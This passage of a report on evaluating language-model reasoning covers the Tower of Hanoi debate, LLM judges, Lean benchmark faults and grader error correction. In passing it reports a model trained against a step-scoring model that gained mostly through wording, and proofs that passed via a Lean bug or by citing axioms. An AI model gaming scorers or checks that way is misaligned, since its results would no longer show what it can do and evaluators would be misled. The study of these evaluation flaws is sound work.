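The models had to list every move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. A program extracted the list, and a simulator carried out the moves. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

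Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy fell to near zero at around eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that reasoning models can't reliably handle problems unlike their training data.

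### Three objections

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment measured its own design. One objection was length. At about 10 tokens per move, the lists grow quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
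| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 or more disks. But the models failed at about eight disks, where the list takes up only 4% of the limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen attributes these failures to models cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Another objection concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper included such cases and counted every reply to them as a failure.

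Lawsen also asked for a different output, a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials and gives no exact success rate.

### Apple's reply

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models also failed on much smaller puzzles. River crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and the models typically made their first error at move four.

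They also pointed out that the first wrong move in the Hanoi puzzle comes early, typically within the first 100 or so moves for ten disks. This is good evidence that the length limit isn't the cause, since a model that runs out of space would make correct moves until the end.

But small, random slips would also produce early errors. If a model had a 1% chance of error on every move, its first error would come at move 100 on average. It would complete 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. At 1%, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 73% of the time, and Claude sometimes failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten.

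To test whether random sampling caused the errors, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It then failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with ordinary sampling. They also put the solution method in the prompt, but the models still failed at nearly the same point. The researchers see this as a failure to follow logical steps.

They replied that code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so writing a program to solve them shows little about reasoning. This is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming courses. But it also means that a model's failure to list the moves can't show that it doesn't know the method.

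### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, which they take as evidence that output length was not the main problem. But an attempt succeeded only if every batch of moves was right, so a small chance of error in each batch could still add up to a large chance of failure.

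On river crossings that have a solution, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These puzzles need little planning, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer crossings but much more planning.

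Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the slip explanation most directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They always used ten disks but asked for only the first *c* moves, and they gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, even though the models only had to apply the given rule at each step.

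Their explanation is that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up, and the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and the number of directions *q* in which the model can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With a hypothetical noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. A fixed noise rate can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse. The formula fitted the Hanoi results of all three models tested. This shows that the steep drop alone is not evidence that reasoning has broken down, though a good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove that noise caused the drop.

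Raju and Netrapalli agree with the Apple team that models fail even when they have the method. The Apple team counts reliable execution as part of reasoning, while Raju and Netrapalli treat the failures as noise in carrying out a known procedure.

Newer models did better, though not uniformly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did best of the six on logic problems, solving every level up to 6. Success at listing Hanoi moves is therefore a poor predictor of success at other kinds of reasoning.

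Their grader rejected any reply with a malformed list, and "collapse" meant that a model did not produce a complete, readable solution within its token limit. A collapse in their results can therefore be a formatting error, a reply cut off by the limit, or a failure to solve the puzzle.

Instructions can also conflict. The Hanoi prompt in *Lost in Context* (2026) tells the model to write only moves, one per line, but then asks for a section of reasoning before them. A strict grader could penalise a model for following either instruction.

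### Executing a procedure or knowing it

Each way of asking for a Hanoi solution tests something different:

| Required output | What success shows | What failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | The model can carry out a long procedure without a slip | It doesn't know the method, made a slip, or stopped early |
| The first *c* moves, with the method supplied | It can follow a given procedure for that long | It made a slip or misunderstood the method |
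| A program that prints the moves | It knows the method, perhaps from memory | It doesn't know the method or made a coding error |

Asking for a program is better for testing whether a model knows the method, and asking for every move is better if people will rely on the model to carry out long tasks without tools. Neither format shows whether the model can work out a method for itself. To test that, an evaluator could change the puzzle's rules so that the well-known program prints illegal moves.

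When a puzzle requires a full list of moves, the score can also reflect the software around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built from language models, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This result measures the whole system, so it can't be compared with the score of a single model writing one reply.

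## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

A grader can test a program by running it, but has to read an argument to judge it. Most reasoning benchmarks avoid this reading by grading only the final answer, but a right answer can come from bad reasoning. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A model can also remember an answer, guess it, or make two mistakes that cancel out.

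### How often right answers hide errors

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured this on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Physicists read 174 of them and recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 by debating each other. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

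The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of these (15.6%) contained an error.

| Where the error was | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an approach the model was exploring, or corrected before the end | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without affecting the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

Only 2 of the 154 right answers, or 1.3%, rested on an invalid argument. Part of one question asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down," reasoning that the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

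The true figure could be somewhat higher. The physicists and the debating models agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and people who know an answer is right may overlook subtle mistakes. The labelling rules were also lenient by a mathematician's standards, because a plausible claim without a proof did not count as an error.

Studies that use stricter standards or weaker models find far more flawed reasoning behind right answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of o1's right answers and none of DeepSeek R1's came with a fully correct solution. These models are old, and *Stress-Testing* itself finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller in the best models. *When Small Models Are Right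 for Wrong Reasons* (2026) classes the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as flawed, though that share depends on the cut-off chosen for its reasoning score.

The final answer therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to the reasoning of current leading models on short-answer questions. It is a poor guide for benchmarks meant to test proofs, and many proof problems have no final answer to check.

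### Judges that know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to find the errors, with and without the reference answer. They averaged the share of faulty solutions a model flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed. This average was 63.7% without the reference answer and 79.6% with it.

The extra errors the judges caught were in solutions with a wrong final answer, where comparing answers is enough to detect a mistake, so catching them doesn't show that the judges checked the reasoning better. The share of these solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, the share fell by 8.3 points, a drop that could be chance. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 88.8%.

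Another test gave seven of the judges a false reference answer that matched the solution's own wrong answer. Their flag rate for these solutions was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. The opposite test paired 50 sound solutions with false reference answers that contradicted them. The flag rate rose by 58 points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the working.

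An evaluator who wants to grade reasoning should therefore include a test that withholds the answer from the judge, and report separately how well the judge finds reasoning errors in solutions that reach right answers and in those that reach wrong ones.

### Marking by experts

Olympiad markers give each proof 0 to 7 points under a scheme that sets out what each part is worth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent such marking is by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

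Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a case for every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair each case was. The model gave more ratings to the marks that looked most promising or had few ratings so far. This reduced the grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier method.

Partial credit can make a model's proofs look better than they are. *QEDBench* counts a university-level proof as a pass only if experts give it at least 0.9 out of 1. On analysis problems, models often averaged about 0.88 but had lower pass rates. If every proof scored 0.88, the average would be 0.88 and the pass rate would be zero.

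MathArena, the evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, has used several kinds of marking. The official juries of two university contests, Putnam 2025 and Miklós Schweitzer 2025, marked the models' proofs. For USAMO 2026, three language models marked each solution by a rubric. MathArena took the lowest of the three marks, and people then reviewed every solution. Taking the lowest mark protects against a lenient model, but the human review matters because one overly strict model can pull the mark down.

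MathArena has since retired these contests, partly because the best models had become too good at them. One of its newer tests avoids having to grade proofs by asking models to prove statements known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to determine whether the model claimed one. In 168 responses to the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

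### Judges that reject valid proofs

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate to doctoral-exam level. Experts with PhD-level training decided whether each proof was valid, distinguishing fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They read every proof to the end because the first error is often harmless and a fatal one may come later.

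| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

*For the last column, another language model compared each judge's explanation with the experts'. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.*

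GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, treating omitted routine steps, equivalent wording or harmless notation as real errors. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. Of these, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as a false claim or an unjustified leap, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

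Judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues had removed the easy cases. They ran a screening model several times on each proof and kept only the proofs on which its verdict varied.

To grade their own benchmark, they trained a judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The judge evaluates each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if the judge accepts it every time. On 94 proofs held out from training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

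The judge mostly repeated its verdict across the eight readings, including its mistakes. A single reading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones, while all eight accepted 79.4% and 15.0%. If the readings had been independent, all eight would have accepted only 19% of the valid proofs and almost none of the invalid ones. By the score formula from the start of this report, the error rates with eight readings would shrink a true 10-point gap between two models to 6.4 points.

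### Marking students' work

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 224 handwritten high-school exam answers that had been converted to text. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best of four judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the same mark as the expert on 37.9% of the answers and was at least two points off on 26.3%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

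The same judges did better on 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's marks on 67.6% of these, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. The results on model-written solutions are more relevant to a benchmark of models, but about a third of Gemini's marks still differed from the expert's.

Gemini's mark for a student was at least two points off in 64 cases. In 26 of these, Gemini and the experts differed on how heavily to penalise an error. After a calculation mistake, Gemini often gave credit for the steps that followed, while the experts kept strictly to the marking scheme. In another 20 cases, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. In the remaining 18, it misinterpreted solutions that skipped steps or had an unusual layout. A marking scheme should therefore list the steps a solution may leave out.

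### Checking one step at a time

A judge can also look for the first mistake instead of giving an overall mark. In a prompt from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the judge must read from the beginning, stop at the first error and quote it. A solution passes only if every step is correct and justified. The quotation makes the verdict easy to check, but the pass rule would fail most of the physics solutions whose errors did no harm.

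False alarms add up when a judge examines each step separately. If it wrongly flagged 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 45% of sound thirty-step ones.

Finding where an argument first goes wrong is also hard. When the physicists and the debating models in the study by Yeadon and colleagues both found an error, they named the same step only 51.4% of the time. Without the reference answer, the eight judges found the right step in 26.1% of the faulty solutions. A score for a single step is therefore much less certain than a verdict on the whole solution.

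Some language models specialise in scoring the individual steps of a solution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained another model to earn high scores from one of these scoring models. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions removed 43% of its gain in score, so much of the improvement came from wording rather than logic.

### What a formal proof establishes

Proof assistants offer a much more reliable check. In Lean, a widely used one, the evaluator states the theorem and the model writes a proof, both in the same formal language. A program called the kernel then checks that the proof establishes the statement. But the kernel can't check whether the statement matches the original problem.

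Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks and found several ways in which the translation can fail:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the formal statement has only the inequality | The task is easier |
| The assumptions contradict each other | Anything follows from them, so the proof is trivial |
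| The statement subtracts natural numbers, for which Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0 | The meaning can change |
| The original problem is wrong | There may be no proof |

In an example of the last fault, a problem swaps *x* and *u* when it gives the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The solution *x* = 0, *y* = 1 makes *x* + *u*√3 equal to √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

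Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so this total is not a count of faulty problems. A program could prove a fault in 398 cases. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two small proving models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. On another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the models' scores.

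The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof appear to succeed without the kernel's approval, and at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. MathArena uses a tool called Comparator, which prevents models from changing the meaning of the statement they have to prove.

Careful human translation reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed. Language models then audited them and found translation mistakes in 11. In 7 others, the published paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

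Formal proofs also test how well a model can write Lean. On MathArena's September 2026 set of 53 research theorems, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%, although Sol did better on the platform's tests in ordinary language. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that Opus's stronger coding may have helped.

### The closing answer line

Some researchers test which steps in a chain of thought a model relies on by corrupting some of them, giving the altered text back to the model and asking for the answer. If accuracy falls sharply, they conclude that the model relied on those steps. Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* that the line stating the answer can distort this test.

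Garcia divided worked GSM8K solutions into a beginning, a middle and an end, and tested Qwen 2.5-3B. Corrupting the beginning or the middle did not reduce accuracy, while corrupting the end reduced it from 97% to 21%. Most of this drop depended on the end containing a sentence that stated the answer ("The answer is", followed by the number). When Garcia removed that sentence and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the end reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points instead of 76.

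Several controls support this explanation. With only the question and no worked solution, the model scored 6%, so it did depend on the text. Garcia also combined correct and corrupted reasoning with right and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination:

| Reasoning | Accuracy with the right answer line | Accuracy with a wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

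The position of the answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question.

Replacing the answer line can create new problems. One substitute sentence, about verifying the computation, made Qwen 2.5-7B reverse the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. Garcia switched to a more neutral sentence, but the model's accuracy before any corruption still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. On the 76 problems the model solved with either ending, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the answer line and 10.5 without it.

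The models rely mainly on the answer line when they read a finished solution, but these results don't mean that they ignore their reasoning while writing it. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own solution, the model could give the right answer in fewer than 4% of the cases it eventually solved.

The study covers open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and its main claims apply to solutions that end with an explicit answer. The effect weakens as models get larger. In one test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. When a solution had no answer line, corrupting any part of it made almost no difference for the 32-billion-parameter model. Garcia did not test the largest commercial models. For the smaller ones, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy on the question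 alone, recording where the solution states its answer, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn.

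## Measuring the grader's errors and the key's errors

A grader's error rates differ so much between tasks, models and settings that an evaluator can't take them from someone else's study. The evaluator has to measure them on the responses the grader will score.

### Testing a grader on saved responses

The evaluator first saves every response in full, with the extracted answer, the verdict and a note of whether the response hit the length limit. Another grader can then score the same text, so any change in the score comes from the grader and not from a new run of the model. The test has four steps:

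1. Grade all the responses in two ways that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a rule-based checker and a model judge.
2. Have a person read the responses on which the two disagree and decide which are correct, without seeing either verdict.
3. Have the same person read a random sample of the responses on which the two agree, including some that both accepted and some that both rejected.
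4. Scale each sample up to the size of its group, and work out both error rates for each model separately.

Here is how this might look for 1,000 responses from one model:

| Verdicts | Responses | Read | Correct among those read | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 700 | 100 | 99 | 693 | 7 |
| Only the judge accepts | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the checker accepts | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
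| Both reject | 240 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 230 |

*Invented numbers.*

The model got about 749 responses right and 251 wrong. The checker rejected 50 of the correct ones (6.7%) and accepted 11 of the wrong ones (4.4%). Someone who read only the responses on which the two graders disagreed would have found 40 of the 50 false rejections and 4 of the 11 false acceptances. Both graders made the other 17 errors, perhaps because they misread the same notation or relied on the same wrong reference answer. Such shared errors can be common, as they were in the study of nine judges described earlier.

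Skipping the scaling step would badly distort the result, because the person deliberately read more of the doubtful cases. The checker had rejected 45 of the 150 correct responses that the person read, an unscaled rate of 30%.

The evaluator needs separate error rates for each model because models solve different problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that graded without reference answers and rejected 0.6% of the correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A model that solves more of the hard problems would lose more points from that judge's errors.

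### How many responses to label

The false rejection rate, *r*, depends only on correct responses, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, only on wrong ones, so each needs its own sample.

Suppose a grader makes no mistakes on 200 correct responses. If its actual false rejection rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.5%, but not that it is zero. For other sample sizes with no mistakes, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of responses.

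Measuring a rate that isn't close to zero takes more labels. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of correct responses labelled. To estimate a rate of 10% to within 3 points, the evaluator needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

In the invented example, the person read 100 of the 700 responses that both graders accepted and found one wrong. The true share of wrong responses among the 700 could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, or 38 responses. The checker's false acceptance rate would then be about 15% instead of 4.4%.

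Strong models make *f* hard to measure because they give few wrong answers. A model that scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond gets about 20 wrong. Even if the grader rejects all 20, its false acceptance rate could still be 14%. But this uncertainty has little effect on the score, since accepting 14% of the wrong answers would add only 1.4 points.

Labelling several attempts at the same problem gives less information than labelling the same number of attempts at different problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at one problem. By the formula for correlated judges, those eight attempts give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

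### Test cases with known verdicts

Labelling hard science answers takes experts. It is easier to test a grader on answers written so that the correct verdict is known in advance, as Xin did on a large scale with rewrites that keep the meaning. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) used 473 such cases to test their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, with the same prompt and settings as the real scoring.

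| Benchmark | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Empty answers | Errors by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 69 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 48 | 36 | 30 | 1 |

In all three errors, the judge accepted an empty answer. These errors did not affect the study's results, because its software marks empty answers wrong, but they could inflate scores in a system without that rule. The judge rejected all 36 answers that were off by one.

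The judge accepted all 197 correct answers, which puts its false rejection rate below about 1.5% for answers like these. But most were exact copies of the key or differed only slightly, such as by a final full stop. Only 14 used a different mathematical notation, where judges and checkers tend to make mistakes.

The team also compared the judge with a simple program on 105 real answers to GPQA questions. The program could match 72 of them to an option, and it agreed with the judge on all 72. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the other 33, which were free-form answers. The judge had marked 92 of the 105 answers correct, so each mistake among the 33 would change that result by about 1 percentage point. Constructed cases can quickly expose a broken grader, but the answers that are hardest to grade still need labels.

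### Correcting a score for known errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems with a true accuracy, *a*, of 80%, and the grader has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 2%. The grader accepts 720 of the 800 correct responses and 4 of the 200 wrong ones, so the measured score, *m*, is 72.4%. Solving the score formula from the start of this report, *m* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, for *a* gives

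*a* = (*m* − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

In the example this is (0.724 − 0.02)/0.88, which gives back 80%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows that the raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below *f*/(*r* + *f*) and too low when it is above. That point is 17% for the grader in the example, so the grader underrates almost any model worth testing. The more lenient MATH-500 judge mentioned earlier would overrate models whose true accuracy is below 67% and underrate those above.

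The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because *r* and *f* are themselves estimates. Its standard error is approximately

√( *m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + *a*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *a*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ ) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

Here *N* is the number of scored responses, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses that people labelled. With 1,000 scored responses and 200 labels of each kind, the corrected 80% has a margin of error of 4.9 points. Most of the uncertainty from labelling comes from *r*, so labelling more correct responses helps. An approximate rule from Lee, Zeng and colleagues would split the 400 labels into about 342 correct and 58 wrong responses, which would reduce the margin to 4.4 points.

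The raw 72.4% has a margin of only 2.8 points, but its interval doesn't include the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two errors roughly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

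An evaluator who has labels could also estimate accuracy from the labels alone. If the grader's two error rates are equal and it can score as many responses as needed, the correction gives a more precise estimate only when those rates are below about 15%, or about 11% for a model with 80% accuracy. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested was accurate enough. Judges that compare short answers with a key have an easier task and are more likely to be accurate enough.

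### When the correction fails

If *r* and *f* add up to 1, the grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often. The score then contains no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero, which is why *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules this case out in its proof. A sum slightly below 1 still makes the corrected score very unreliable. When the sum is 0.9, an error of 1 point in the measured score becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

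The correction is also inaccurate if the error rates differ for the model being scored. Suppose the evaluator measures a false rejection rate of 10% on one model and applies it to another whose true rate is 15%. If the second model's accuracy is 80%, its raw score is 68.4% and its corrected score is 75.5%, which is closer to the truth but still 4.5 points too low. The corrected score can also be impossible. With the rates from the example, a raw score of 92% becomes 102%.

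Borrowed error rates can even make a comparison worse. In one test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The value of 1 − *r* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. With separate rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

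A warning sign like this doesn't always appear. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the same judge's values of 1 − *r* − *f* did not clearly differ between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the labels:

estimate = accuracy on the labelled responses + *λ* × (grader's score on the unlabelled responses − grader's score on the labelled ones)

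When the grader is poor, the weight *λ* is close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled set has a different share of correct responses from the rest. The labelled responses therefore have to be a random sample of each model's responses, or the evaluator has to adjust for how they were chosen.

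Fiedler asks evaluators to report both error rates with their intervals, the number of labels, and whether the models share these rates. If the judge is poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Wrong answers in the key

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. If a labeler compares a correct response with a wrong reference answer, they will reject it just as the grader did, and the error won't show up in *r*. To find such errors, someone has to solve the problem, or at least check the reference answer independently.

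In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the answer key for the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For about 29% of the questions (±3.7 points), it found published research that directly contradicted the key's answer.

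Evidence that contradicts a reference answer doesn't always prove it wrong, but some of these answers are hard to defend. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, it would probably be a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

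FutureHouse blames the way the benchmark was built. Contributors had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Selecting questions that models get wrong favours those with wrong keys. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 80% of the other 95 correctly. The filter removes those 76 questions and keeps the other 19, along with all 5 that have wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

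Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which made the benchmark, responded with their own review. In a revised version of their paper, they report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. They say this is in line with other expert-level benchmarks. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many objections it takes to count an answer as doubtful. They also plan a continually updated version called HLE-Rolling.

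### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside experts assessed each problem, answer and explanation, and several leading models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions to keep unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models made further suggestions, and the in-house experts chose the final versions.

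| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Not all 1,143 answers were wrong, because some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score. Zhai and colleagues then ran several models on the original and repaired versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose problem or answer had changed.

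| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
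| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

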